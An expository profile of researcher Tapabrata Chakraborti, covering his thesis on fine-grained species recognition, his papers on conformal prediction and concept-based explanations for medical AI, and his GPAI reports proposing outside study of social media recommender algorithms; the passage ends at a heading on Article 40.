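# Tapabrata Chakraborti: career, research on trustworthy medical AI, and work on AI governance

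## Education, academic posts and role in the Global Partnership on AI

Tapabrata Chakraborti, who also goes by Rohan, is a machine learning researcher at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for AI, and at University College London (UCL). He also teaches at the University of Oxford. Most of his research is on AI for medicine, particularly cancer, and aims to give clinicians a reliable measure of how uncertain a system's answer is and reasons they can follow. Since 2021 he has also co-written policy reports for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative. In some of these, he and his co-authors ask social media companies to open their recommendation algorithms to outside study. He also co-wrote a related journal article with eleven others, including the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. *Generative AI models should include detection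 mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023) argues that a company should have to supply a tool for detecting its model's output before it releases the model.

His papers and the GPAI reports spell his surname Chakraborti, while Oxford's web pages and the catalogue record of his doctoral thesis use Chakraborty. Both are romanisations of the same Bengali name, and anyone looking for his work has to search for both. An older homepage of his uses both spellings and gives Rohan as a nickname. The bibliography site CSAuthors, on its page *Tapabrata Chakraborti*, lists at least 64 papers from 2014 to 2025, though some works appear twice, as a preprint and in published form.

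### Training in India and New Zealand

Chakraborti took bachelor's and master's degrees in electrical engineering before he turned to computer science. His homepage does not name the university, but he came to his doctorate from Jadavpur University in Kolkata. His master's thesis, supported by India's University Grants Commission, was on recognising faces and facial expressions. In 2014 he published a paper with K. Das Sharma and A. Chatterjee on face recognition using a single training photograph of each person. His first medical subject was tracing blood vessels in images of the retina, which he worked on in 2013 and 2014 in a joint project of Jadavpur and the University of Münster. He then spent a year on character recognition in a project that the Indian Statistical Institute ran with the University of La Rochelle.

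He moved to the University of Otago in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 2015. The university's Graphics and Vision Research Group announced that year that he would study fine-grained recognition as a PhD student with Brendan McCane and Steven Mills, two Otago computer scientists. McCane, Mills and Umapada Pal of the Indian Statistical Institute were his regular co-authors on the papers that came out of the doctorate.

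The research won the Diane Campbell Hunt Memorial Award. His profile at Christ Church, Oxford, attributes the award to the thesis, but the thesis is dated 2019, and the University of Otago's notice for his August 2018 seminar, *Collaborative Representation and Learning of Fine-grained Categories of Image Data* (2018), dates the award to 2017.

### The thesis: telling similar species apart

The thesis, *Collaborative Learning of Fine-grained Visual Data* (Chakraborty, 2019), is about a weakness of image classifiers. A classifier is a model that learns from examples labelled by people to assign an input, such as an image or a post, to one of several categories, usually with a score for each. By the late 2010s, classifiers could tell a bird from a car about as well as a person can, but telling one species of bird from a close relative was still an open problem.

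There are several reasons for this, and they make each other worse. Two related species may differ only in a small patch of plumage, while two photographs of the same species can have entirely different backgrounds, so most of the variation in the pictures is unrelated to the species. There are few photographs of endangered species, which makes the training set lopsided, and a classifier can do well on average while failing on the rare birds. Labelling the pictures also requires experts, who are expensive. The usual remedy is transfer learning, which takes a network trained on a large general collection of images and adjusts it on the small specialised one. Chakraborti judged this inadequate for categories so similar to each other.

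His alternative came from face recognition, which has much the same difficulty: many people, few pictures of each, small differences between them. The technique is collaborative representation. A computer first turns each image into a list of numbers, its features. Write the features of each training image as a column, and put the columns for all the images of all the species side by side to form a matrix X. Call the features of a new image y. The method looks for a set of weights α, one for each training image, such that the weighted mix Xα comes close to y without any of the weights growing large. That means minimising

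‖y − Xα‖² + λ‖α‖²

where the first term is the error of the reconstruction and λ is a positive number that sets the penalty on large weights. Setting the derivative to zero gives (XᵀX + λI)α = Xᵀy, with I the identity matrix, and therefore

α = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The penalty matters more for similar species than for dissimilar ones. Near-identical images give near-identical columns, and without λ a tiny change in the new photograph could then change the weights drastically, or the inverse might not exist. The formula also needs little computation, because everything to the left of y depends only on the training images. The computer calculates that part once, then finds the weights for each new photograph with a single matrix multiplication.

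The method takes one class at a time, keeps only the weights on that class's images, and measures how far this partial mix is from y. It then chooses the class with the smallest error. In a simple example with two features, species A has one training image, (1, 0), species B has one, (0.8, 0.6), the new image is (0.99, 0.14), and λ is 0.1. Multiplying matching features and adding the results shows that the new image is close to both species, with similarities of 0.99 to A and 0.88 to B. The weights are 0.68 for A and 0.30 for B. A's part alone misses the new image by 0.34 and B's by 0.75, so the method chooses A, by a wider margin than the raw similarities would suggest. The margin is wider because the two training images reconstruct the new image together, so B gets weight only for what A does not already account for.

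Most classifiers work differently. A support vector machine, for instance, looks for a boundary between the classes, and a handful of examples may do little to determine where that boundary should go. In *Collaborative representation based fine-grained species recognition* (Chakraborti, McCane and colleagues, 2016), the collaborative method did better than support vector machines and some other modern classifiers. The thesis's first of four contributions was to show that the approach suits fine-grained recognition. The second was to build automatic background suppression into the formula, which addresses the problem of birds being photographed against different backgrounds, such as leaves or sky.

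For the third contribution, he built the collaborative cost function into a deep neural network that learns from labels and into clustering algorithms that sort images without them. In *CoCoNet*, the network version, Chakraborti, McCane and colleagues (2019) placed a collaborative layer after the convolutional layers, which extract visual patterns. They trained the whole network together so that the features could adapt to the reconstruction, whereas an ordinary pipeline fixes the features before the collaborative step begins. In an ablation study, which compares a system with versions of itself that lack some part, the full network consistently outperformed its components. The clustering work won a best student paper award at New Zealand's image and vision computing conference in 2018.

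The last contribution was several new benchmark datasets of images of butterflies and birds from New Zealand and India, which other researchers can use to test their methods.

### Posts since 2019

Chakraborti has worked from Oxford since 2019, but his profiles differ on where in the university he began. His older homepage, which dates from soon after he arrived, lists him as a postdoctoral researcher in the Department of Engineering Science, working on explainable AI for medical images as part of a computer vision project named Seebibyte. The University of Oxford's *Tapabrata (Rohan) Chakraborty* profile places him at the Big Data Institute, a centre for health data research, from 2019 to 2022, and a GPAI report from November 2021 also gives the institute as his address. He probably started in Engineering Science and then moved, or held positions in both, and the later profile lists only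 the institute for the whole period.

Chakraborti's move from bird images to pathology slides left him with much the same problem, because both have subtle differences between categories and few images labelled by experts. Titles from 2020 and 2021 in his bibliography reuse the phrase "fine-grained" from his work on birds to describe work on microscopy and tissue images.

The Oxford profile, as it stood in November 2026, gives the following posts as current:

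- At the Alan Turing Institute he is a Theme Lead in Frontier AI Assurance and scientific lead for the AI workstreams of UK-India Vision 2035, a partnership between the two countries.
- At UCL he is a Principal Research Fellow in AI and machine learning and an honorary associate professor in engineering. A seminar biography, the University of Warwick's *Dr Tapabrata (Rohan) Chakraborty*, places the fellowship in the UCL Cancer Institute.
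- At Oxford he is Lead Tutor for the information engineering paper in the engineering degree, College Lecturer in Computer Science at Christ Church, and a fellow of Linacre College. The Warwick biography makes the Linacre fellowship an honorary one.

Chakraborti's teaching ranges from discrete mathematics, probability and models of computation for first- and second-year undergraduates to advanced courses in computer vision and deep learning. He holds a Fellowship of the Higher Education Academy, a British qualification for university teachers, and is an editor with the journal *Springer Nature Computer Science*.

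The Turing and UCL share his research group, TRAIL. Both Oxford profiles give its full name as the Transparent and Reliable AI Lab, while the Warwick biography has "Responsible" instead of "Reliable". The group uses "assurance" to mean building models that people can explain and trust by design. It mostly tests its methods on cancer, combining images with text and genetic data. According to the University of Oxford profile, TRAIL has funding from Roche and Google Health, and his Turing team won a Praxis Auril award for exchanging knowledge between public and private organisations. Profiles of this kind are self-descriptions (the Christ Church one is in the first person), so they are more reliable about his titles than about how important his achievements are.

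He has co-founded two ventures outside the universities. He was technical director of the first, Geia Ltd, a software consultancy that helped small firms cut their energy use and won a Callaghan Innovation Award. The more recent one, the Social Data Science Alliance, advises businesses on whether their AI tools comply with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. He and his GPAI colleagues have written policy advice on the same law.

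### The Global Partnership on AI

GPAI began in 2020, on the initiative of Canada and France, to give governments advice on AI from researchers. Its experts met in working groups, including one on responsible AI, and wrote reports with the help of centres of expertise such as CEIMIA in Montreal. The reports give their authors' personal opinions, and their proposals do not bind GPAI or its member governments.

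Chakraborti's profiles describe GPAI as "part of OECD", the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. That description fits the present arrangement better than the one in place when he did most of his GPAI work. In July 2024 the members of the two bodies agreed to combine their work on AI in a single partnership under the GPAI name. In May 2025 the OECD's AI website published GPAI's *Social Media Governance project* (2025), a summary of the previous year's work. The earlier reports he co-wrote include the statement that GPAI is a separate entity from the OECD, and the same sentence still appeared in October 2024.

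He has been with the social media project since its first report, *Responsible AI for Social Media Governance* (Knott, Hannah and colleagues, 2021). He also co-authored its sequel, *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2022); the report that first set out the detection proposal, *State-of-the-art Foundation AI Models Should be Accompanied by Detection Mechanisms* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2023); and a brief on the Digital Services Act, *Social Media Governance Policy Brief* (Knott, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024). Each of these has ten or more authors, but he is first author of *Crowdsourcing annotations for harmful content classifiers* (Chakraborti, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2024), a pilot study of political hate speech in India. Four of his co-authors on that study are at Jadavpur, the university he had left nine years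 before.

Chakraborti's profiles call him an "invited expert" with GPAI, but the reports of November 2022, July 2023 and October 2024 list him as an invited specialist. In the reports, "expert" means a member of the working group. CEIMIA's *Transparency mechanisms for social media recommender algorithms* page also uses "GPAI Expert" only for the two project leaders it names, and lists him on the working committee. The label is a poor measure of standing, since Bengio was also an invited specialist on the July 2023 report.

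Dino Pedreschi of the University of Pisa and Alistair Knott led the project, and by October 2024 Susan Leavy of University College Dublin led it with them. Through Knott, the project has strong ties to Otago's computer science department, where Chakraborti took his doctorate. Victoria University of Wellington's *Ali Knott* page shows that Knott worked in the department from 1998 until he moved to Wellington in 2022, so he was there for the whole of Chakraborti's time. Otago's notice names McCane and Mills as Chakraborti's supervisors, and they, not Knott, co-wrote his doctoral papers. Two more members of the GPAI group, David Eyers and Andrew Trotman, were at Otago when the first report came out and stayed there after Knott left. That report used New Zealand as its case study, and three of its eleven authors were then in Otago's computer science department. Chakraborti, by then at Oxford,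 most likely joined through these former colleagues.

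## Measuring and explaining uncertainty in medical AI

A model that diagnoses 95% of patients correctly can still do little better than guess for some of them. Developers usually report one accuracy figure for a whole test group, and a doctor cannot tell from it whether the next patient is an easy case or a hard one. *Clinical AI tools must convey predictive uncertainty for each individual patient* (2023) gives this as a fundamental reason why AI is still rare in clinics, despite the thousands of papers published on medical AI every year. Developers borrowed their methods from fields such as computer vision, where average accuracy is a sensible goal, but a doctor has to answer a patient who asks "Are you sure?" Chakraborti is the second of four authors on this comment in *Nature Medicine*, with Christopher Banerji, Chris Harbron of Roche and Ben MacArthur.

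The comment separates two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in knowledge, and another test or better training data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noisy measurements and natural differences between people, and nobody can remove it entirely. A doctor needs to know which kind is present, because only epistemic uncertainty is a reason to order more tests. In practice the two overlap. For example, a wearable device gives the doctor more information about a patient but also adds noisy readings.

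Most classifiers attach a probability to each answer, but doctors cannot simply rely on it because it is the model's internal score. A badly trained model can give migraine diagnoses a 95% probability when far more than one in twenty are wrong. The proposed remedy is conformal prediction, which checks these scores against patients whose diagnoses doctors already know, then turns them into a set of possible answers that contains the true one at a chosen rate.

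### How conformal prediction works

Suppose a hospital has a model for diagnosing headaches and wants the model's sets of possible diagnoses to contain the true one 90% of the time. It sets aside 99 calibration patients, who have confirmed diagnoses and whose records were not used to train the model. Each patient's score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true diagnosis. A probability of 0.9 gives a score of 0.1, and a probability of 0.2 gives a score of 0.8, so higher scores mean the model did worse.

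The hospital then sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and uses the 90th as its cut-off. In general, for n calibration patients and an error rate α, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here, that is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

Suppose the 90th score is 0.7. A new patient's true diagnosis is unknown, so the hospital checks each candidate and keeps those that would score 0.7 or less, which are those with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, only the first enters the set. If it gives them 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20, the first two do, and the doctor can see that the prediction is uncertain.

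The guarantee assumes only exchangeability, which means that the calibration patients and the new patient were equally likely to have arrived in any order. If this holds and no scores are tied, the new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the first 90, in which case the set contains the true diagnosis.

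This argument holds even if the model is poor. If the model is overconfident, true diagnoses often get low probabilities, so the calibration scores rise and the sets grow. If the cut-off were 0.92, any diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.08 would enter the set, and the two patients above would get two and three diagnoses. The argument does assume exchangeability, which can fail when a hospital buys a new scanner or a new disease appears. During the COVID-19 pandemic, automated sepsis alerts gave so many false alarms that some hospitals switched them off.

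### From the average patient to the individual

The *Nature Medicine* comment describes conformal prediction as giving "a rigorous assessment of uncertainty for each individual". The prediction set does depend on the patient, but the guarantee is only for marginal coverage, the rate at which the sets contain the truth, averaged over everyone. Conditional coverage is the same rate for a particular kind of person or group.

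The sets can contain the true diagnosis much less often in one group of patients than they do on average. If they contain it for 95% of patients in a group that makes up 80% of the population, and for 70% of patients in the remaining 20%, the average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, which meets the hospital's target. But among 1,000 patients, the sets miss the true diagnosis for 40 of the 800 in the larger group and 60 of the 200 in the smaller one.

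Chakraborti's most substantial paper on the subject, *Personalized uncertainty quantification in artificial intelligence* (Chakraborti, Banerji et al., 2025), is about this gap. It states that the guarantee is marginal and that groups with little calibration data are more likely to fall short of it. The paper appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and came out of workshops that the Turing and Roche held in 2022 and 2023. Chakraborti led the 16-author paper as first and corresponding author.

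They compare conformal prediction with older methods and favour it because it works with any model and assumes little about the data. Bootstrapping refits a model on many resampled versions of the data, which takes a lot of computing. Bayesian methods start from assumed probabilities and update them with data. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of a neural network and measures how much its outputs vary. Each method makes different assumptions, so two of them can give different ranges for the same patient even when both nominally have 95% coverage.

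The first of their eight "grand challenges" is to extend the guarantee to individuals. Exact conditional coverage is impossible without assumptions about how the data are distributed, unless the method lists every diagnosis, which would be useless. To guarantee a shorter list for one particular patient, the method would need data from other patients just like that one, and there are none if the records are detailed enough.

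Guarantees for groups are easier to provide. A hospital can calibrate separately for each age group, for example, which statisticians call Mondrian conformal prediction. Lu, Lemay and colleagues had already compared ordinary and group-calibrated sets across skin types in *Fair Conformal Predictors for Applications in Medical Imaging* (2021), using images of 114 skin conditions, 11 of them malignant. However, calibrating by group leaves fewer calibration patients in each one. In the headache example, a group that makes up a fifth of the population would have about 20, and its cut-off would be the 19th of 20 scores, so a couple of unusual patients could change it substantially. With eight patients or fewer, the hospital would have to list every diagnosis to guarantee 90% coverage. The groups also must not overlap, and separate guarantees for women and for people over 60 do not imply one for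 women over 60.

Chakraborti and his co-authors state, as is usual, that the guarantee holds for a calibration set of any size. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, accept the mathematics but object to how readers interpret it. The 90% is an average over many possible calibration sets as well as many patients, whereas a hospital is likely to calibrate once and then use the same cut-off for months. If the calibration sample is small, the patients in it may happen to be easy cases, and the prediction sets for all later patients will then be too small.

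They tested this on images of colon tissue, which a model had to sort into nine types. The target coverage was 90%. With only 10 calibration images, coverage fell below 85% in 19% of calibrations, but with 200 images this shortfall disappeared. The 19% is close to the expected value. With ten images, the cut-off is the largest of the ten scores, so coverage falls below 85% if all ten images come from the easiest 85% of cases. The chance of that is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. The same kind of calculation gives about 6% for the 99 patients in the headache example.

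This makes the first grand challenge harder. Calibrating by group is the standard way to make coverage fairer, but it also produces the small samples that Kladny and colleagues warn about. A hospital would do better to collect more calibration data from small groups than to rely on the coverage guarantee.

Several of the other challenges also concern who is missing from the data. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the equity challenge with genetic risk scores. People of European ancestry provide 86% of the data in genomic studies, and the scores work much worse for everyone else. Missing data is a separate challenge, since whole groups can lack the same test result for the same reason. Another is multimodal AI, which combines scans, slides and genetic data and has to give sensible uncertainties for patients who have only some of these. Multi-scale modelling poses a similar problem within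 one type of data. For example, a model may examine a lung scan both as a whole and close up around a nodule.

Monitoring is difficult because calibration usually happens once, offline, while a model in use needs constant checking. Some newer methods adjust the cut-off after each outcome, but in many clinics the outcome takes months to arrive. For explainable AI, the paper suggests giving reasons for every diagnosis in the set, so that a pathologist could see which cells point to the most likely answer and which to the alternatives. The last challenge is generative AI, where it is unclear what a set of possible answers would be. Two sentences can differ in every word and state the same fact, so the paper suggests identifying the key facts in an output and measuring the uncertainty of those. The paper is a research agenda and reports no experiments.

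### Reasons that a clinical team can check

A set of two diagnoses shows a doctor that the model is uncertain, but gives no reasons for either diagnosis. Banerji, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Train clinical AI to reason like a team of doctors*, a comment in *Nature* on which Chakraborti is again second author, this time of five. They start from the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for a human overseer to understand their limitations and decide when to use them. They expected many clinical systems to come under scrutiny, and pointed out that there were few established technical ways to comply. An amendment has since postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

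The paper argues that the two usual kinds of explanation are inadequate. One highlights the pixels that mattered most to a decision. This can expose an obvious error, such as relying on a doctor's pen marks beside a mole. But when the highlighted pixels are in the mole itself, even an experienced dermatologist may be unable to tell whether they mean anything. The other builds fixed rules into the model, and these tend to fail in complicated cases, where doctors most need help.

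Their alternative is modelled on the meetings where specialists decide how to treat a cancer patient. A radiologist and a pathologist cannot read each other's images, so they discuss concepts that both understand, such as the stage of a tumour or the frailty of the patient. A concept bottleneck model similarly predicts features that a human can name, then bases its decision on them. For a mole, these might be asymmetry, an irregular border and colour. If the model gets the stage of a tumour wrong, the team can see and correct the error, and the model then recalculates its recommendation. Some versions also measure how much a prediction depends on "unknown concepts", patterns outside the named list, so that the team can investigate or discard the prediction.

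Despite its title, the comment does not propose a team of models. A developer could extend the idea by building one, with separate models for scans, slides and blood tests that each pass concepts to a shared final step. Conflicts between their outputs could alert the doctors. Concept bottleneck models existed before the comment, and Banerji and his co-authors report no trial of their own. They do cite evidence that clinicians place more trust in tools that present such concepts. More trust is an improvement only if the concepts are correct and the decision actually depends on them.

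*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025), on which Chakraborti is second of five authors, studies a fault called leakage, in which the value a model gives one concept also carries information about something else. Its example is a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. Suppose the model gives grade as a number between 0 and 1, and anything above 0.5 counts as high. In training it could settle on 0.8 for high-grade tumours that have spread and 0.95 for those that have not. A doctor sees "high grade" both times, but the final step of the model treats the two numbers differently. If the doctor corrects the grade, the information about spread is lost too, and the recommendation may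 change for a reason unrelated to grade.

The usual way of training encourages this. Developers often train both halves of the model together, to minimise

λ × (error on the concepts) + (error on the final answer)

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. A small λ leaves the model free to use the concept values for whatever improves the final answer. Parisini and colleagues showed this in an artificial task with two yes-or-no concepts, where the right answer was yes if either concept was present. When they set λ to 0.01, the values for the first concept followed the final answer more closely than the concept itself.

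Their definition of leakage uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Leakage occurs when a learned concept carries more information than the true concept does about the final answer or about the other concepts. Their scores for these two cases were better than earlier measures at predicting how a model would behave when someone corrected its concepts. They traced leakage to a small λ, an incomplete list of concepts, a final step of the wrong form, and concept values that can hold too much detail. Training the two halves separately and reducing each concept to yes or no prevents leakage but usually lowers accuracy.

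*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) argues that when the list of concepts is incomplete, it is unclear in what sense a leaky model is less interpretable. In its experiments, experts could still correct leaky models that had been suitably trained. Partial explanations are still useful, since doctors often give them too. The disagreement over leakage is partly about what an explanation is for. If a doctor only needs to be able to correct the model, some leakage may be tolerable. But the kind of oversight the AI Act describes requires more, because an overseer who does not know that a recommendation depends on hidden signs of metastasis cannot judge when to rely on it.

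### Tests on skin lesions and cancer tissue

Two recent studies with Chakraborti as corresponding author apply conformal prediction to patients' images. The first, *Conformal uncertainty quantification to evaluate predictive fairness of foundation AI model* (Bhattacharyya, Pal and Chakraborti, 2025), uses it to examine whether a skin lesion classifier works equally well for different patients. Umapada Pal was also a co-author during Chakraborti's doctoral years.

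They used two public image collections. They took 23,254 images in eight classes from ISIC 2019, whose patients are mostly Caucasian. The other collection, ASAN, has 12,209 images of Asian patients in twelve classes. Google's Derm Foundation, a large model already trained on skin images, turned each image into a list of numbers, and a small neural network used these to choose the diagnosis. Some conditions were rare. ISIC had 11,557 images of ordinary moles but only 239 of dermatofibromas, a benign growth. To compensate, they regularly checked which classes the network handled worst and showed it more images from those classes.

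The network correctly classified 70.3% of the ISIC test images and 68.8% of the ASAN ones. The extra attention to difficult classes helped on ISIC, where the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, rose in all eight classes, including from 0.26 to 0.57 for dermatofibroma. The paper reports a similar trend on ASAN, but its table shows the F1 score falling in eleven of the twelve classes, mostly by a small amount.

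The target coverage for the conformal sets was 80%, and the observed rate closely matched it. Most ISIC sets held one or two diagnoses. In one case, the network ranked basal cell carcinoma first at 43.9%, and the correct diagnosis, squamous cell carcinoma, was second in the set at 42.5%. A doctor shown only the top answer would not have known how close the two were. In another case, the set held three diagnoses but missed the correct one, which an 80% target allows for one patient in five.

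The evidence on fairness is weaker than the title suggests. Across age and sex groups of ISIC patients, the true diagnosis was among the top two 80% to 100% of the time. This is reassuring, but it is not a measure of coverage, and the paper does not give a coverage rate for each group. ASAN has no data on age or sex. The most direct comparison by ethnicity comes from a single classifier trained on both collections, using the six conditions found in both. The table gives the percentage of cases of each condition that the classifier identified correctly.

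| Condition | ISIC (mostly Caucasian patients) | ASAN (Asian patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 65% | 59% |
| Ordinary mole | 80% | 65% |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 71% | 36% |
| Squamous cell carcinoma | 21% | 64% |
| Actinic keratosis | 72% | 74% |
| Dermatofibroma | 33% | 91% |

Overall accuracy was 72.5% on ISIC and 65.4% on ASAN, but this modest gap averages out very large differences in both directions. The collections come from different hospitals, so ethnicity may not be the cause. Coverage by group and by disease would show whether the conformal sets make up for these differences. The calibration sets, with 1,488 and 985 images, were large enough for an overall guarantee, but not necessarily for one specific to a rare disease. If sampled in proportion, dermatofibroma would have had only about 15 of the ISIC calibration images. The paper's stated next step is clinical validation.

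The second study, *Generating crossmodal gene expression from cancer histopathology improves multimodal AI predictions*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, introduced PathGen, a model that estimates a tumour's gene activity from a tissue slide. Measuring which genes are active improves predictions of the tumour's grade and the patient's survival, but the test is slow and expensive, and most cancer patients never get it, whereas pathologists routinely prepare tissue slides. PathGen is a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and removes the noise step by step, guided by features of the tissue image, until it produces plausible values for several groups of genes. A second model combines these values with the image to predict grade and survival, and conformal prediction supplies sets of possible grades and bounds on risk.

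The team used two public American collections covering brain, kidney, uterine and breast cancers. Adding the generated gene data gave significantly better predictions than the slides alone (p < 0.05). The results did not differ significantly from those with real gene data (p > 0.05), though this does not establish that there is no difference. Generated data cannot contain anything about a patient that is absent from the slide, so the improvement must come from what PathGen learned by training on slides paired with real gene measurements. It could still be wrong about a tumour with unusual genes but ordinary-looking tissue. The conformal guarantee applies to the predicted grade and risk, not to the individual gene values.

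Christ Church's *Novel research demonstrates the power of AI to transform cancer care* names Chakraborti as the team's leader and quotes him as seeing "huge potential for improving cancer care at scale". The team's own summary, *Crossmodal Generative AI improves Multimodal Cancer Predictions*, more modestly presents PathGen as a cheap way to estimate which patients would benefit from a real gene test, not as a replacement for the test. That use would need a further study in which doctors order tests based on PathGen's predictions and researchers check whether the doctors chose the right patients.

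## Opening social media algorithms to outside study

A recommender system is the AI that chooses and orders the items in a user's feed. It learns what people like from what they click, share or ignore, and shows them more of it. This creates a feedback loop, because people can only click on what the system has already chosen to show them. The GPAI social media project that Chakraborti works on started from the concern that this loop could narrow a user's feed or lead some users towards extreme material.

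Suppose a user likes politics and sport equally and clicks on half the posts about each. If the feed happens to contain six posts about politics and four about sport, the user clicks on three about politics and two about sport. A system that only counts clicks will infer that the user prefers politics and show more of it. Dividing clicks by the number of posts shown would correct this mistake, but the system would still learn nothing about subjects it had stopped showing.

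In their 2022 report, Knott and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Google DeepMind in which this kind of loop narrows what users see. A drift towards extremes would also need a human bias for the system to build on. There is some evidence that people tend to share posts that express negative moral emotions, mention political opponents or contain falsehoods. Chakraborti and his co-authors call this a "prima facie" cause for concern, meaning a reason to investigate, but they do not treat the effect as established because the public evidence conflicts.

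### Why outside studies disagree

Boxell and colleagues (2017) found that political polarisation in the US had grown most among people over 65, who used social media less than younger people. This is evidence against social media being the main cause. However, older people are more likely to trust what they read online, so the age groups differ in more than how much they use social media.

Other researchers have studied the recommendations themselves. Ledwich and Zaitsev (2019) examined 800 political channels on YouTube and found that recommendations tended to lead away from extreme ones. But YouTube's public data showed only what the site would recommend to an anonymous user with no viewing history, and recommendations depend on that history. Ribeiro and colleagues (2020) used automated accounts to follow recommendations and found routes from milder right-wing channels to more extreme ones.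 Those accounts also had almost no viewing history, and they followed links by simple rules that no real person follows.

To establish cause, researchers have to change the recommender system for some users and not others. Wolfowicz and colleagues (2021) came close to this in a study of young adults in East Jerusalem who were new to Twitter. One group told Twitter about their existing contacts when they joined, and the other did not, so the system had less information about them. After four months there was no overall difference in radicalisation between the groups, though the effect varied with the structure of a person's social network. The sample was small, and the researchers could not be sure that everyone had followed the instructions.

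A company can do this much better with an A/B test, which gives two randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a system and compares the outcomes. Because the groups are random, they should be about equal in age, politics and contact with extremist recruiters. Any difference in outcomes too large to be chance must then come from the system. Companies already run such tests routinely, mainly to find the version that keeps people on the platform.

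Twitter published one large comparison of this kind. When it introduced its personalised feed in 2016, it kept some users on a reverse-chronological feed. Huszár and colleagues (2022) compared over 11 million of these users with over 46 million who had the personalised feed. Users with the personalised feed were often more than twice as likely to see political posts, and the feed amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in every country studied except Germany.

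The results on extremes were more reassuring, because far-left and far-right politicians generally got less amplification than moderates. Knott and colleagues reply that if only a small minority of users moved towards extremes, the average would hardly change. This is a fair point, but it means no average could settle the question. They therefore suggest a separate analysis of users who already see some extreme content.

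A/B tests have weaknesses too. Users in the two groups talk to each other, which blurs the difference between the groups. A test also compares only the versions the company tries, so if both push users towards extremes equally, it will find no difference. A test lasting a few weeks could miss a slow change in someone's views. Twitter's comparison group was unusual because it had gone without the personalised feed for years.

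### The proposed fact-finding study

The group proposed that outside researchers and company staff jointly run what it called a fact-finding study. The researchers would first agree on a design with the company's engineers, lawyers and managers, and register the hypothesis in advance so that the company could not publish only the results it liked. Researchers "embedded" in the company under a non-disclosure agreement would then check that the study went as planned. Both sides would publish the results as an ordinary scientific paper.

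The study would examine terrorist and violent extremist content, because companies and governments were already working together on it. It could measure how often users search for or engage with such content, or how often they engage with related material such as hate speech. The first measure is closer to the main concern but gives little data, since platforms delete terrorist content when they find it. If one user in 100,000 engages with it during a test, two groups of a million will have about ten such users each, and a rise to 15 in one group could easily be chance. Hate speech is more common, but a user who engages with it may be arguing against it and is not necessarily moving towards terrorism.

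The group proposed using records from old A/B tests to address the deletion problem. These records might show who engaged with a post before the company recognised it as terrorist content. Using them would also avoid the need for a new experiment on users.

Jonathan Stray, of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and his colleagues argue that research on harms alone is too narrow, because changing a recommender system also affects its benefits. They also point out that there is often no neutral version to compare with. For example, a reverse-chronological feed would make no sense on YouTube. Knott and colleagues accept both points and compare the problem to setting a speed limit, where policymakers need accident statistics even though there is no natural limit. Knott's group does not propose a law against amplifying harmful content, which they think would be very hard to draft.

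### Privacy and company secrets

The group argues that the study would be safe because it would publish only averages over very large numbers of users, which reveal nothing about any individual. It would also report what an algorithm does to users rather than how it works, so competitors would learn little. Their main evidence is Twitter's own study, which the company's legal and privacy teams approved.

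This argument is convincing for a study as large and simple as Twitter's, but less so for the analyses that matter most here. Few people engage with extremist content, and dividing them further by country or past behaviour could leave groups of only a few people. A minimum group size would help, as would differential privacy, which adds noise so that the results are almost the same whether or not any one person's data is included. The argument about company secrets is also weaker when a study compares several versions of an algorithm. Competitors would learn something about the algorithm's design from a report that one version led to more hate speech and a description of how that version differed.

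In 2022 a working group of the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, an industry body, discussed the proposal with companies, governments and citizens' groups. Participants saw little danger in the published results and were more concerned about what the embedded researchers would see. They also asked whether users who accepted a platform's terms of service had consented to this kind of research. Twitter's lawyers had required no further consent, partly because the company had created the two groups to improve its product, not for research. An experiment designed with outsiders to study extremism could not rely on that reason, although a study of old records might.

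A company also has a reason to refuse that no privacy technique can remove, which is that the results might be embarrassing.

### Twitter and the Christchurch Call

The group came closest to running its study at Twitter. New Zealand's government, which had worked with the company since a terrorist livestreamed his attack on two Christchurch mosques in March 2019, arranged the talks. Twitter's team for machine learning ethics and transparency informally offered to run the study using the same method as Huszár and colleagues. The company wanted to combine the study with a trial of software that would let outsiders query Twitter's data without receiving a copy. The software came from OpenMined, an open-source community. The initial talks about using it did not continue.

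In September 2022, Jacinda Ardern, then New Zealand's prime minister, announced a larger initiative of this kind with the US government, Twitter, Microsoft and OpenMined, to build tools for independent research on algorithms. She announced it at the summit of the Christchurch Call, an agreement between governments and technology companies to eliminate terrorist content online. Knott and colleagues welcomed the initiative but did not want to wait for the tools, since Twitter's published study had not needed them. They also wanted to talk directly to company engineers, because companies had mostly sent lawyers and policy staff to the discussions.

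Elon Musk took over Twitter in late October 2022, as the group's report was going to press. In early November the company laid off almost all of the ethics team that had made the offer. The group says it never got an A/B test approved at any company.

Access of this kind was possible. When the 2022 report came out, academics from Toronto and Berkeley were already working inside Meta on an experiment with Facebook's recommender system. They aimed to increase the social support that users get online, which is probably easier for a company to accept than a search for harm.

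### From voluntary access to Article 40

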